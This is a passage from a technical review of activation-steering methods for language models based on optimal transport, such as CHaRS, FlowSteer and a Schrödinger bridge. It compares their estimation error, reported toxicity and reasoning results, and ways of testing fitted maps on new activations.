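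CHaRS had a higher success rate than the mean shift on all seven models. The gains ranged from one prompt out of 104 on Qwen2.5-14B (94.2% to 95.2%) to seven on Gemma-2-9B (91.3% to 98.1%). The CHaRS results use the number of clusters, K, that worked best on these same prompts, and success showed no clear trend as K increased. The mean shift had no such setting to tune, so part of the advantage may be due to selection.

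Abdullaev and colleagues also compared ways of pairing the clusters on Qwen2.5-7B. With five clusters, the transport plan succeeded on 95.2% of the prompts, while pairing each cluster with its nearest neighbour succeeded on 76.9%, worse than the mean shift. But with seven clusters, nearest-neighbour pairing reached 94.2%, one prompt fewer than the transport plan's best result. Estimating a variance for every coordinate of every cluster lowered the success rate to 86.5%. They suggest that there may have been too little data to estimate the variances, which is plausible with about 80 harmful prompts per cluster.

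CHaRS reduced toxicity more than the coordinate-wise affine map from Activation Transport. On 1,000 prompts, the share of toxic continuations was 0.67% with the affine map and 0.53% with CHaRS on Gemma-2-2B, 1.93% and 1.23% on Llama-3-8B, and 1.80% and 1.03% on Qwen2.5-7B. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 2% to 6% higher with CHaRS. This comparison doesn't show what the clusters contribute, because it leaves out the mean shift, which reduces toxicity about as well as the affine map.

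CHaRS also worked when applied to an image generator, with maps fitted on 512 prompts. When 44 people compared pairs of images, they preferred CHaRS to the affine map 54% of the time for a cyberpunk style and 79% for a sketch style.

### Why the clusters can cancel out

Makarov proves that the displacements, averaged with the cluster shares as weights, always equal the mean shift. Let p_i and q_j be the shares of the source and target clusters, a_i and b_j their centroids, and π_ij the mass that the plan sends from i to j. By definition,

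p_i D_i = Σ_j π_ij b_j − p_i a_i.

Now add this up over all source clusters. Column j of the plan sums to q_j, so the first term becomes Σ q_j b_j, the target mean. The second becomes Σ p_i a_i, the source mean. Therefore

Σ p_i D_i = δ

for every plan that respects the shares, whether sharp or blurred.

In the political example, the sharp plan gives 0.3 × (−6.67, 3) + 0.7 × (0, 3) = (−2, 3). A completely blurred plan sends both clusters to the target mean, with displacements (−9, 3) and (1, 3), and their weighted average is again (−2, 3). Subtracting the identity from the push at x gives

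push(x) − δ = Σ (w_i(x) − p_i) D_i.

A clustered map can therefore differ from the mean shift only at activations whose routing weights differ from the cluster shares.

With the settings in the released CHaRS code for toxicity, the clustered map hardly differs from a mean shift. The code uses four clusters of text averages and divides each squared distance by the median squared distance to the centroids. Makarov found that a typical token's routing weights were within 3% of the cluster shares, and that the average push was within 3% of the mean shift.

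High dimension makes this likely. Suppose tokens fall into two equally large clusters whose centroids are 10 apart, and each cluster has variance 1 in each of 4,096 coordinates. A token's squared distance is about 4,096 to its own centroid and 4,196 to the other, so the code gives its own cluster only about 2% more weight than the other. Under the Gaussian mixture that motivates CHaRS, the token would be e^50 times as likely to belong to its own cluster as to the other.

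Makarov then ran the paper's code with edits at every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Granite-3.1-2B and compared CHaRS with adding the mean shift at the same places. The eight tests covered each combination of two models, two strengths and two measures. Before the run, he set margins of 10% for toxicity and 2% for perplexity, and he counted the methods as equivalent only if the whole 90% interval for their difference lay inside the margin. The methods met this criterion in all eight tests, with estimated differences of at most 3.1% in toxicity and 0.3% in perplexity.

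Makarov fitted each method once, so the tests don't measure variation between fits. They also don't refute the jailbreaking results, which used last-token activations. When Makarov fitted the default map on last-token activations, it left 34% less toxicity on Granite at strength 3 than the corresponding mean shift did.

### Maps with narrower routing

Makarov clustered individual tokens to get a map that can differ from the mean shift. The tokens, about 30,000 per side, came from 2,000 toxic and 2,000 non-toxic comments. This selective map has 32 clusters, a sharp plan and a bandwidth a tenth as large, but the nearest cluster still gets only about a third of a token's weight on average.

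The table shows how much more or less toxicity each map left than the mean shift, on 3,000 prompts with edits at one layer.

| Map | Gemma, strength 2 | Gemma, strength 3 | Granite, strength 2 | Granite, strength 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHaRS defaults | +5% | +2% | +1% | +1% |
| Selective, 32 clusters | −16% | −39% | −29% | −61% |
| Selective, 4 clusters | −16% | −31% | −1% | −18% |
| Nearly constant map | −22% | −30% | −14% | −29% |

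At strength 3, the 32-cluster map left 37–39% less toxicity than the mean shift on Gemma and 51–61% less on Granite, across three random starts of k-means. At strength 1, the two methods did not differ significantly. At equal strength, the 32-cluster map made the text somewhat less fluent, with 17% higher median perplexity on Granite at strength 3. But to reach the same low toxicity, the mean shift needs a strength of about 3.7 on Gemma and 4.4 on Granite, and at those strengths its perplexity is higher than the 32-cluster map's.

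The measured gain depends partly on the classifier. Makarov's main toxicity classifier was trained on the same collection of comments that the fitting data came from. With a classifier for offensive language, the gain at strength 3 was only 9% on Gemma and 18% on Granite. With a third classifier, the gain was 56% on Granite and not statistically significant on Gemma. Makarov also chose the configurations partly from pilot runs on the test prompts.

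The nearly constant map in the last row is the best reason to doubt that the benefit comes from treating tokens differently. It uses the same 32 clusters and plan, but its routing is so wide that every token gets almost the same push. It also ignores the cluster shares, so this push is an equal average of the displacements and differs from the mean shift by 15% to 18% of its length. It still left 14% to 30% less toxicity. On Gemma, the selective map was not significantly better than the nearly constant map at strengths 2 and 3, though on Granite it was.

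One likely reason is that the clusters with the longest displacements contain profanity and slurs. If those clusters are small, weighting all clusters equally increases their influence. The constant push also moves activations 4% to 10% farther in the mean shift's direction than the mean shift itself does, so some of its advantage comes from the larger push.

The sharpness of the plan matters much more once the routing is narrow. With the stronger penalty from the CHaRS code and nothing else changed, the selective map reduced the text to repeated fragments at strength 3. A blurred plan sends every cluster towards the same target mean, so each displacement also removes what distinguishes that cluster from the others, and strength 3 triples the displacement. In the political example, this would move the political centroid from 10 to −17 on the topic coordinate.

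Maps are less stable when they leave out the cluster shares. At the default bandwidth, restarting k-means on the same data moved the average push of such maps by 12% to 29% of its length. With the shares included, refitting moved the average push much less, because the identity ties it to the mean shift. Compressing the model's weights to 4 bits and refitting moved it by 11% to 13%, about as much as the mean shift moved.

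Restarting k-means doesn't show how much a map would change with new comments. The three restarts for the 32-cluster map gave similar toxicity, but they all used the same comments. Refitting on part of the data doesn't show it either because, as Makarov points out, switching to a new independent sample moves a mean √8, or about 2.8, times as far as refitting on 80% of the original sample.

### What the theory of finite targets covers

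The earlier theorem gives a dimension-free rate of n^(−1/2) for targets that consist of finitely many points, and it might apply to centroids. In this semi-discrete problem, there are K target points y_j with shares q_j, and the Monge map sends x to the point with the smallest value of ‖x − y_j‖² − g_j. The offsets g_j set the size of the region sent to each point so that the point receives its share.

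With two target points, the boundary between the regions is a hyperplane perpendicular to the line joining them. The points fix its direction, so the only unknown is its position, a single number in any dimension. If each point has half the mass and the user knows the source exactly, 2,000 target examples determine the shares to within about 1.1 percentage points. On average, 0.9% of the source then goes to the wrong point. If the points are 10 apart, each mistake adds a squared error of 100, so the map error is 0.9. In general, the constant in the rate depends on the number of points, their distances and shares, and the source density near the boundaries.

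For a clustered map, this theory describes only how the source is divided among known destinations. In the theorem, the sample contains the target points themselves, but centroids are averages, each with an error of V/n_i, and V usually grows with the dimension. The target activations are also spread around their centroids, whereas the semi-discrete map would move every activation onto one of the K centroids. In the Gaussian example with 32 clusters, this gives an error of more than 4,000.

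CHaRS avoids that collapse by shifting activations, but this produces a different map. With a fixed bandwidth, the Jacobian of the shift is proportional to the covariance between the displacements and the source centroids under the routing weights. This matrix is generally not symmetric, so the edit is generally not the gradient of any function, and more examples don't make it approach the Monge map.

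### Learning a velocity with flow matching

FlowSteer replaces the clusters with a neural network. *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching* (Li, Bergner and colleagues, 2026) uses it to shorten the written reasoning of three models. The source activations come from steps where the model reconsiders or changes its approach, and the target activations from steps that carry out the solution. FlowSteer edits only the tokens that separate one step from the next.

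Flow matching trains the network as follows:

1. Draw a source activation x₀, a target activation x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the point x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t·x₁ on the straight line between them.
3. Train the network v(x_t, t) to predict the displacement x₁ − x₀ from the point and the time alone.

To edit an activation, the user starts at x and follows the predicted velocity from t = 0 to t = 1. The paths of many pairs can pass near the same point, and the best prediction there is the average of their displacements. How mass moves through a point depends only on this average velocity, so a perfectly learned flow turns P into Q exactly.

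The plain method failed because a few coordinates in the activations were huge. Li and colleagues scaled each coordinate by its median and interquartile range, separately for source and target, and used a loss that limits the influence of large errors. Without both changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model answered almost no questions correctly.

They also found that activations could get stuck where the predicted velocity was small, so they added a push towards higher target density and lower source density. They computed this push by approximating both distributions as Gaussians with independent coordinates. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the push raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's score from 4 to 10. With the push, the full method no longer has the exactness property of a perfectly learned flow.

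The networks have six or eight layers and roughly 50 to 190 million parameters, judging by the overhead they add. Li and colleagues trained them on activations from 1,000 to 3,600 mathematics questions. Each question contributes many reasoning steps, but steps from the same question are not independent examples.

They used two kernel-based distances and the Fréchet distance to measure how well the edited activations matched the target. The Fréchet distance is the Gaussian formula for W2² applied to sample means and covariances. The table gives the Fréchet distance and the average accuracy over five benchmarks.

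| Model | Distance, no edit | Distance, mean shift | Distance, flow | Accuracy, no edit | Accuracy, mean shift | Accuracy, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 8,227 | 4,640 | 690 | 44.2% | 56.5% | 58.0% |
| R1-7B | 22,785 | 17,158 | 4,701 | 68.5% | 73.1% | 74.5% |
| QwQ-32B | 67,647 | 44,988 | 5,658 | 81.4% | 82.4% | 87.1% |

The flow's answers were also 3% to 9% shorter than the mean shift's. The flow came far closer to the target distribution than the mean shift did, but its gains in behaviour were more modest. The accuracies come from single runs. The distances were measured on data from the same training collection as the fitting data, so they don't show how well the match holds on new kinds of text.

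The comparison also leaves out rescaling. If FlowSteer scales its output back with the target's medians and ranges, that step alone acts as a coordinate-wise affine map, which could account for part of the improvement in distance without any network. Comparing FlowSteer with that affine map would show how much the flow adds.

### Why a flow need not be the Monge map

A perfect flow ends at the target distribution however the training pairs are drawn, but the route, and therefore the map, depends on the pairing. The earlier two-coordinate Gaussian example shows the difference. The source has independent coordinates with standard deviations 2 and 1, and the target has the same standard deviations but a correlation of 0.6. If the pairs are drawn independently, we can solve the flow exactly:

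T(x₁, x₂) = (0.95x₁ + 0.63x₂, 0.16x₁ + 0.95x₂).

This map produces the target covariance exactly, but its matrix isn't symmetric, so by Brenier's theorem it isn't the Monge map. Its average squared displacement is 0.51, compared with 0.325 for the Monge map, and its map error is 0.19.

Li and colleagues reduce this problem by pairing source and target activations within each training batch so that the total squared distance is small. This would lead to the Monge map if the batches were large enough to represent both distributions, but in 4,096 dimensions they rarely are. Even the nearest of 2,000 targets can be almost as far away as a typical one, and the best pairing is then hardly better than a random one. FlowSteer also computes these distances on scaled activations, which changes the map that the pairing tends to produce.

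### Guarantees for trained networks

The n^(−1/2) bound of Chewi and colleagues for restricted classes of maps also covers classes of neural networks, but it applies to estimators that fit a convex function and use its gradient, not to flow matching. FlowSteer's networks also have more than 10,000 parameters per training question, so a bound that grows with the number of parameters divided by n would be useless. A bound can depend on the size of the weights instead, but then the user has to assume that a network with small weights can represent T0.

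For flows, there is a simple bound on how errors in the velocity affect the result. Start the true flow v and the fitted flow v̂ at the same activation. The distance between them grows because the velocities differ, and because v̂ can stretch a gap that already exists. If v̂ stretches distances at a rate of at most L, then

W2(T̂#P, Q) ≤ e^L · (average of ‖v̂ − v‖² along the true flow)^½.

The same expression bounds the distance from the fitted map to the map of the perfect flow. The factor is 2.7 at L = 1 and 148 at L = 5. The bound doesn't give the number of examples needed to learn v. No flow can improve on the slow minimax rate for unrestricted maps.

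The training loss includes an unavoidable part as well as the velocity error, because even a perfect network can't predict which pair produced a given point. If P and Q are both the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions and the pairs are independent, a perfect network has an average squared loss of 4,096 × π/2, or about 6,430. A velocity error of 100, more than 20 times the estimation error of a mean shift, would raise this by only 1.6%. Comparing the losses of two networks on the same new pairs is more informative, since the unavoidable part is the same for both.

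### A Schrödinger bridge with a support gate

*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that trains no network. It uses a Schrödinger bridge, the random process that leads from P to Q while staying as close as possible to Brownian motion. Pairing the start points with the end points is an entropic transport problem. Dalili and colleagues rescale all activations to the same length, use the squared angle between them as the transport cost, and solve the problem with Sinkhorn's algorithm on the two samples.

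The method edits an activation by moving it in small steps towards nearby desired examples and away from nearby undesired ones, weighting the examples by the fitted bridge. A separate rule sets the step length and shortens the steps if the activation already points in the desired direction. The ideal bridge ends exactly at Q, but this practical version is not guaranteed to.

The main experiments measure the model's behaviour, not how closely the edited activations match the target distribution. The table compares the bridge with the mean shift. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative answers, and toxicity is an average classifier score.

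| Model | TruthfulQA, no steering | TruthfulQA, mean shift | TruthfulQA, bridge | Toxicity, no steering | Toxicity, mean shift | Toxicity, bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B | 29.1 | 37.9 | 40.3 | 0.255 | 0.076 | 0.138 |
| Mistral-7B | 36.9 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 0.207 | 0.167 | 0.096 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0 | 61.0 | 68.1 | 0.218 | 0.152 | 0.107 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.8 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 0.194 | 0.119 | 0.114 |

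The mean shift achieved low toxicity on Falcon, but its perplexity was 76, compared with 15 for the bridge. The bridge slows text generation by 32% because every edit compares the activation with the stored examples. Using a quarter of the examples and two steps per edit reduced the slowdown to 7% and lowered the TruthfulQA score by just 1.8 points, so the number of examples was probably not the main limit on behaviour.

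The part that is easiest to reuse is the support gate, which weakens the edit on prompts unlike the fitting data. It works as follows:

1. Score how close the prompt's last activation is to both sets of examples, weighting the examples by the fitted bridge.
2. Compare this score with those of reference prompts from the intended task, and let r be the share of reference prompts with better support.
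3. Choose a threshold c and multiply the strength of the edit by (1 − r)/(1 − c), or by 1 if r is below c.

With c = 0.9, a prompt with less support than 95% of the reference prompts is edited at half the usual strength, and one with less support than all of them is not edited. On prompts like those in the reference set, the average strength falls by only 5%.

Every map discussed so far can have a small average error over P and still have large errors on activations that P rarely produces. The gate addresses this weakness. Dalili and colleagues also tested a simpler gate based on the distance to the nearest undesired examples. On Llama-3.1-8B, they applied it to four steering methods, including the mean shift, all fitted on TruthfulQA. With the gate, accuracy on general knowledge and school mathematics stayed close to the unsteered model's, but TruthfulQA scores fell by 1.8 to 4.5 points.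 The bridge method computes its own gate once, at the end of the prompt, so it can't adjust if the generated text later drifts from the fitting data.

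## Choosing a map for 2,000 examples: a worked calculation

The error formulas for these maps are hard to compare when each comes with a different example. This section applies them all to one synthetic case to show which maps are worth fitting with 2,000 examples per side.

The source and target are Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions. Their principal directions, called components below, have variances 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/4,096. The total variance is 8.9, and the first 50 components hold half of it. The source and target means are 1 apart, about a third of an activation's typical distance from the mean of its distribution. If the covariances are equal, leaving the activations unedited gives a map error of 1, so a useful map must have a smaller error.

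### How realistic the variances are

*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that the variances of last-token activations fall roughly as a power of their rank. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports that this power rises with layer depth and falls during training. With a power of 0.8 instead of 1, the total variance would be 22, and with 1.2 it would be 4.6. The error of a mean shift changes in the same proportion.

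A more direct check is the number of components that hold 98% of the variance, which is about 3,430 in the synthetic case. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026) counted 3,477 at one layer of OPT-6.7B but only 2 in Qwen3-8B. Both models have 4,096 coordinates, the same number as the synthetic case. The synthetic case therefore resembles some models and is badly wrong for others, so a user should plot the variances before relying on its figures.

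### What each map costs to estimate

The mean shift has an estimation error of 2 × 8.9/2,000, or 0.009. The typical error is therefore 9% of the shift's length.

For the Gaussian map, with variances 1/i and 1/j, the term λ_iλ_j/(λ_i + λ_j) in the first-order formula simplifies to 1/(i + j). Summing this for i and j from 1 to 50, with the diagonal terms counted twice, gives 67.3, so a full matrix on the first 50 components adds 67.3/2,000 = 0.034 to the estimation error of the mean shift. Rescaling the 50 components one by one uses only the diagonal terms and adds 0.002.

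The matrix adds almost four times as much estimation error as the mean shift, even though it has only 1,275 free entries and the mean shift has 4,096. This is because all the matrix's entries concern high-variance directions. Counting parameters would therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

For a matrix on all 4,096 components, the sum is 5,674 and the formula gives an error of 2.8. This figure shows only the scale of the problem, because the formula doesn't hold when n is below d. The formula treats the Gaussian map as a differentiable function of the covariances, which *Wasserstein F-tests for Fréchet regression on Bures-Wasserstein manifolds* (2024) describes for positive definite matrices. A covariance matrix computed from 2,000 examples in 4,096 dimensions isn't positive definite. Even the distance between two Gaussians is hard to estimate when the dimension and sample size are similar,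 and *Random Matrix-Improved Estimation of the Wasserstein Distance between two Centered Gaussian Distributions* (2019) proposes an estimator for that case.

With 2,000 examples, a map fitted with a pseudo-inverse erases about 1.3 of the total variance of 8.9, and that loss alone makes the map worse than no edit.

### When a better fit is worth the cost

Suppose the target is more spread out than the source in the first 50 components, but the directions of the components are the same. If its standard deviations there are 30% larger, a mean shift leaves an approximation error of 0.3² × 4.5 = 0.40. Matching covariances by fitting the matrix removes that error and adds only 0.034. If the standard deviations are only 5% larger, the mean shift leaves an error of 0.011, and fitting the matrix adds more error than it removes. Rescaling the components one by one still reduces the total error, because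 it removes the same 0.011 and adds only 0.002.

Rescaling is also the better choice at 30%, since it removes the whole 0.40 mismatch and adds only a fraction of the matrix's estimation error. The matrix is worth fitting only if the correlations differ too. For example, rotating the target's two most variable directions by 30 degrees leaves a mismatch of 0.032 that rescaling can't remove. Estimating all 1,225 correlations among the 50 components adds about that much error. Estimating only the correlation between those two directions adds 0.0003, so a user who suspects this rotation is better off fitting only that correlation.

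These calculations assume that the user knows the components, which can be estimated from a large collection of unlabelled text. Activation Transport rescales the raw coordinates instead. If the components are randomly oriented relative to the coordinates, the 30% difference in 50 components appears as a difference of about 16% in every coordinate. Rescaling each coordinate then stretches the 50 components too little and all the others too much, so it removes only half of the mismatch and leaves an error of about 0.20.

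### A rule for adding parameters

In all the comparisons above, a parameter or group of parameters is worth adding only when the mismatch it removes exceeds its estimation error. The additions with the least estimation error should come first, and later ones should be judged only on the mismatch that remains. In the 30% example, rescaling leaves no mismatch for the matrix to remove.

In practice, the user has to estimate the mismatch from the same samples, and noise makes the estimate too large. Two samples of 2,000 from the same distribution appear to differ by about 0.034 in their covariances on the first 50 components, which equals the error added by estimating the matrix. *Measuring dependence between random vectors via optimal transport* (2021) reports a similar upward bias in measures of dependence based on the Gaussian formula for W2 and proposes correcting it by shrinking eigenvalues.

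On average, the observed mismatch is the true mismatch plus the estimation error. The true mismatch therefore exceeds the estimation error when the observed mismatch is more than twice that error. For the 50 scales, this threshold is about 0.0045. A 5% difference in spread produces an observed mismatch of about 0.014, well above the threshold.

The factor of two works for groups that the user chose in advance. If the user tests all 4,096 scales separately and keeps those that pass, about 16% will pass by chance even when none of them differ. Rescaling those 640 or so would add 57% of the error that rescaling all 4,096 would add, because they have the largest errors.

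The rule also applies to the mean shift. In the synthetic case, the whole shift removes an error of 1 and adds an estimation error of 0.009. But shifting along a single component of variance v adds an estimation error of 2v/n, so if the means hardly differ along a very variable component, it is better not to shift along it.

### Entropic and unrestricted maps

People often choose the penalty ε of an entropic map to match the typical squared distance. Makarov notes that the CHaRS code does this for cluster centroids: its "adaptive" setting uses the median cost as ε. In the synthetic case, the mean squared distance between individual source and target activations is 18.8. With ε set to 18.8, the formula from Janati and colleagues implies that even the most variable component keeps only 11% of its spread, and the tenth keeps about 1%. The map error with unlimited examples is 8.6, over eight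 times the error of no edit.

A smaller ε can't solve this problem with 2,000 examples. Every output is an average of target examples, and the mean squared distance from the correct answers to the nearest such average is at least 1.3. So if the covariances are equal, no choice of ε can do better than making no edit. Balakrishnan and colleagues also point out that statisticians still need better ways to choose ε from data.

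An unrestricted map has almost no chance of working on the synthetic Gaussian. The closest of the 2,000 target activations is still at a squared distance of about 12 from a correct answer, so copying a target activation does worse than mapping every input to the target mean, which has an error of 8.9.

Real activations may be easier because they seem to vary locally in fewer directions. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured this in six older models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The two-neighbour estimate peaked at 19 to 22 directions in the middle layers, and a related estimator gave 11 to 17 in the final layer. An approximate calculation puts the two-neighbour estimate for 2,000 draws from the synthetic case at about 80. But the paper's measurements used about 1,800 activations per layer and included every token of each passage, which probably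 lowered its estimates.

At intrinsic dimensions s = 10, 15 and 20, the rate n^(−2/s) is 0.22, 0.36 and 0.47. These values omit a constant factor, so they give only an order of magnitude. If the constant equaled the total variance, the errors would be about 1.9, 3.2 and 4.2, all worse than making no edit.

### The maps compared

The next table assumes equal covariances and includes the error of the mean shift for every map that has one. An estimation error of 0.01 corresponds to a typical error of a tenth of the shift's length.

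| Map | Estimation error at n = 2,000 | Examples per side for an error of 0.01 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shift | 0.009 | 1,800 | Differences in spread and correlation |
| Mean shift and 50 component scales | 0.011 | 2,200 | Correlations, and spread in the other components |
| Coordinate-wise affine map | 0.013 | 2,700 | Correlations between coordinates |
| Four clusters, one shift each | 0.036 | 7,100 | Differences in spread within clusters |
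| Mean shift and a matrix on 50 components | 0.043 | 8,500 | Covariance outside the 50, and anything nonlinear |
| Full Gaussian map | about 2.8, scale only | 570,000 | Anything nonlinear |
| Entropic map, ε = 18.8 | 0.005 | 900 | Nearly all variation between activations |
| Unrestricted smooth map, s = 10 to 20 | 0.22 to 0.47 times an unknown constant | 10^15 to 10^29 if the constant is 8.9 | Jumps |

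The entropic map needs the fewest examples to estimate but has by far the largest approximation error of the maps with a fixed form. The table omits trained flows because no formula gives their estimation error.

### With 200 or 20,000 examples

The best choice changes with the sample size. This table gives the total map error, estimation and approximation combined, for the two examples in which the target is more spread out. The estimation errors are larger than before because a wider target is harder to estimate. For example, when the standard deviations are 30% larger, the matrix's estimation error at n = 2,000 rises by a factor of 1.3², from 0.034 to 0.057.

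| Target spread in 50 components | Map | n = 200 | n = 2,000 | n = 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% larger | Mean shift | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 5% larger | Mean shift and 50 scales | 0.12 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 5% larger | Mean shift and 50 × 50 matrix | 0.46 | 0.046 | 0.0046 |
| 30% larger | Mean shift | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.41 |
| 30% larger | Mean shift and 50 scales | 0.16 | 0.016 | 0.0016 |
| 30% larger | Mean shift and 50 × 50 matrix | 0.69 | 0.069 | 0.0069 |

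With 200 examples, the mean shift is the best choice for the 5% difference, and it beats the matrix even for the 30% difference. The matrix beats the mean shift only when the difference in spread exceeds about 38% at n = 200, 10% at n = 2,000 and 3% at n = 20,000. For rescaling, the thresholds at the same sample sizes are about 8%, 2.3% and 0.7%.

Even 20,000 examples are too few for the full Gaussian map. The first-order formula gives an error of 0.28 for the map's matrix, and the terms the formula drops would increase that error. At best, the map would do somewhat better than a mean shift in the 30% example but still far worse than rescaling. For an unrestricted map, going from 2,000 to 20,000 examples lowers the guaranteed error by 37% at s = 10 and by 21% at s = 20.

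Both the toxic and the non-toxic set need the extra examples. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) found that the variance of a direction fitted to a fixed set of concept examples and N random ones falls roughly as 1/N on images, tables, text and multimodal data. Because the concept examples were fixed, this variance comes only from the random ones. In the synthetic case, 200 toxic and 20,000 non-toxic comments give a mean shift with an error of 0.045, half the error with 200 of each. Adding more non-toxic comments would hardly reduce it further.

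### What would change the ranking in real activations

Dependence between tokens changes which column of the table applies. If the 2,000 activations are 100 tokens from each of 20 texts, with a within-text correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to only about 180 independent examples. Rescaling is then no longer worthwhile for the 5% difference, nor is the matrix for the 30% difference. At the same correlation, 100 tokens from each of 2,000 texts come close to the n = 20,000 column, at least for estimating averages.

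Heavy tails leave the error of the mean shift unchanged but make scales and correlations harder to estimate. Suppose some texts produce unusually large deviations in every direction at once, so that each component has a kurtosis of 9 instead of the Gaussian 3. The estimation error from rescaling the 50 components then rises from 0.002 to 0.009, and the error from the matrix rises from 0.034 to about 0.10. For the 5% difference, rescaling stops reducing the total error at a kurtosis of about 10.

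If the activations form clusters that need different shifts, an affine map may not be able to provide them. Estimating a separate shift for each of four equal clusters adds 0.027 to the estimation error of a single shift. This is worthwhile if the clusters' true shifts differ from the mean shift by more than 0.16 in root mean square, which is 16% of the mean shift's length. With 32 clusters, the threshold is 53%. At n = 200, it is 52% even with four clusters. These figures assume that each activation receives only its own cluster's shift.

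A few dominant components, like those in Qwen3-8B, can make even the mean shift unreliable. If the first two components held 98% of the variance and the variance of the others stayed the same, the total variance would be 370 and the error of the mean shift would rise from 0.009 to 0.37. With 200 examples, the error would be 3.7, far worse than no edit. Nearly all of this error lies along the two dominant components, so leaving them out of the shift reduces the estimation error to 0.007 at n = 2,000, but the shift then doesn't correct any real difference between the means along them.

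The most variable components also may not be the ones that matter most to the model's performance. When Li and colleagues kept only the top 50 components of the activations in Pythia-6.9B, accuracy on science questions fell from 89.6% to 32.7%. Removing only those 50 gave an accuracy of 90.6%. A map with a matrix on 50 components doesn't discard the others, but most of its estimation error is in directions that are hardly needed for this task. Rescaling is easier to extend to more components because its break-even point is about 2.2% for every component, however small its variance. Rescaling all 4,096 components adds an estimation error of only 0.0044, about an eighth of what the matrix on 50 adds.

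## Testing a fitted map on new activations

We could calculate the errors above because we knew the Monge map in the synthetic case. Nobody knows the Monge map for real activations, so a user has to judge a fitted map from data. The test data must come from texts that were not used to fit the map. Tokens from the same text resemble each other, so dividing them between the fitting and test data would make the map look better than it is.

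### Why a good fit on the training sample proves nothing

An optimal matching sends the 2,000 recorded source activations exactly onto the 2,000 recorded target activations, so W2 between the edited activations and the target sample is 0. The same is true of a random matching, in any dimension and for any pair of distributions, so this score can't be used to judge the map. In the standard Gaussian example with 4,096 coordinates, the nearest-neighbour map built from the optimal matching has an error of about 8,200 on new activations, while making no edit has an error of 0.

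Simpler maps have a milder form of the same problem. A fitted mean shift always moves the source sample's mean exactly onto the target sample's mean, so checking that the means match on the fitting data only tests the code. Noise also makes the two sets look easier to separate than they are. Two samples from the same Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions appear to be 2 standard deviations apart along the fitted shift with 2,000 examples each, and 5.7 apart with 250 each.

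### Why the empirical Wasserstein distance misleads

Editing new source activations and computing W2 between them and new target activations also fails as a test in high dimension, because two independent samples from the same distribution are far apart. For two samples of 2,000 points from the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, the best matching has an average squared distance of roughly 7,800, although the true W2 is 0.

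A useless map can even get a better (lower) score than a perfect one. Sending every activation to the target mean gives an average squared distance of 4,096, while a perfect map gives 7,800. A map that keeps only about 5% of each activation's deviation from the mean gets the lowest score. A user who chose the blur of an entropic map by this score would therefore pick a map that erases nearly all differences between activations.

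Subtracting a baseline helps somewhat. The user computes the squared distance between two independent edited samples and between two independent target samples, and subtracts half of each from the score. The perfect map then scores about 0 and the collapsed map about 200, which is the right order, but the true difference is 4,096.

Genans and Wintenberger provide a quick check of whether the empirical W2 is worth computing. The average squared distance from new activations to their nearest recorded ones is a lower bound on W2² between the recorded sample and the distribution it was drawn from. In the previous section's synthetic case, this average is about 12, while the squared length of the whole mean shift is 1, so an improvement the size of that shift would be hard to see in the empirical W2.

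### Other ways to compare edited and target activations

The Fréchet distance has a smaller bias of the same kind. Between two samples of 2,000 from the standard Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, it is about 3,600, although the true distance is 0. Shrinking every vector in one sample by 44% would lower it to about 2,800. Even with unlimited data, the Fréchet distance can't distinguish a distribution with one cluster from a distribution with two if they have the same mean and covariance.

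Comparing the samples along one direction at a time largely avoids this bias. Two samples of 2,000 from the same Gaussian have a squared one-dimensional W2 of only about 0.003 times the variance. Random directions are a poor choice, because a shift of one standard deviation along a single direction appears as a shift of about 0.016 standard deviations along a typical random direction, half the standard error of the difference between the sample means. It is better to choose directions deliberately, such as the direction of the mean shift, the leading principal components, and sums and differences of correlated coordinates.

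Kernel distances such as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compare the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples. A common measure of similarity is exp(−‖x − y‖²/h), where the width h determines which differences the MMD can detect. In the Gaussian example, nearly all squared distances between activations are close to 8,192. With h = 82, the similarity of nearly any two activations is about e^(−100), so nearly all maps get the same score. With h far above 8,192, the MMD mostly compares means.

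The same map can look much better on one score than on another. When Li and colleagues tested FlowSteer on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, they also scored the mean shift, which reduced the Fréchet distance by 44%, the MMD by 32%, and a kernel distance based on a cubic polynomial by 94%.

A classifier can detect differences that the user did not think to check. The user trains it on half of the test data to tell edited activations from real target activations, then measures its accuracy on the other half. An accuracy of 50% means that it found no difference, but it may have had too few examples. If the edited activations miss the target mean by half a standard deviation in one unknown direction, the best possible classifier would be right 60% of the time. A simple linear classifier trained on 1,000 activations of each kind in 4,096 dimensions would be right about 52% of the time, which is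 hard to distinguish from guessing when the standard error is 1.1 percentage points.

None of these scores can detect a map that, like the rotation in the first section, matches the target distribution but sends individual activations to the wrong places.

### Choosing among candidates with the semi-dual objective

The criterion mentioned earlier for choosing among convex functions φ, called the semi-dual objective, scores the map itself, which is the gradient of φ:

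J(φ) = average of φ(x) over new source activations + average of φ*(y) over new target activations,

where φ*(y) is again the largest value of ⟨x, y⟩ − φ(x) over all x. With unlimited data, the Monge map has the lowest J. In the one-dimensional example from the first section, the values are:

| Map | J | Twice the excess over the lowest J | Map error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit, x | 7 | 10 | 10 |
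| Mean shift, x + 3 | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Monge map, 3 + 2x | 2 | 0 | 0 |

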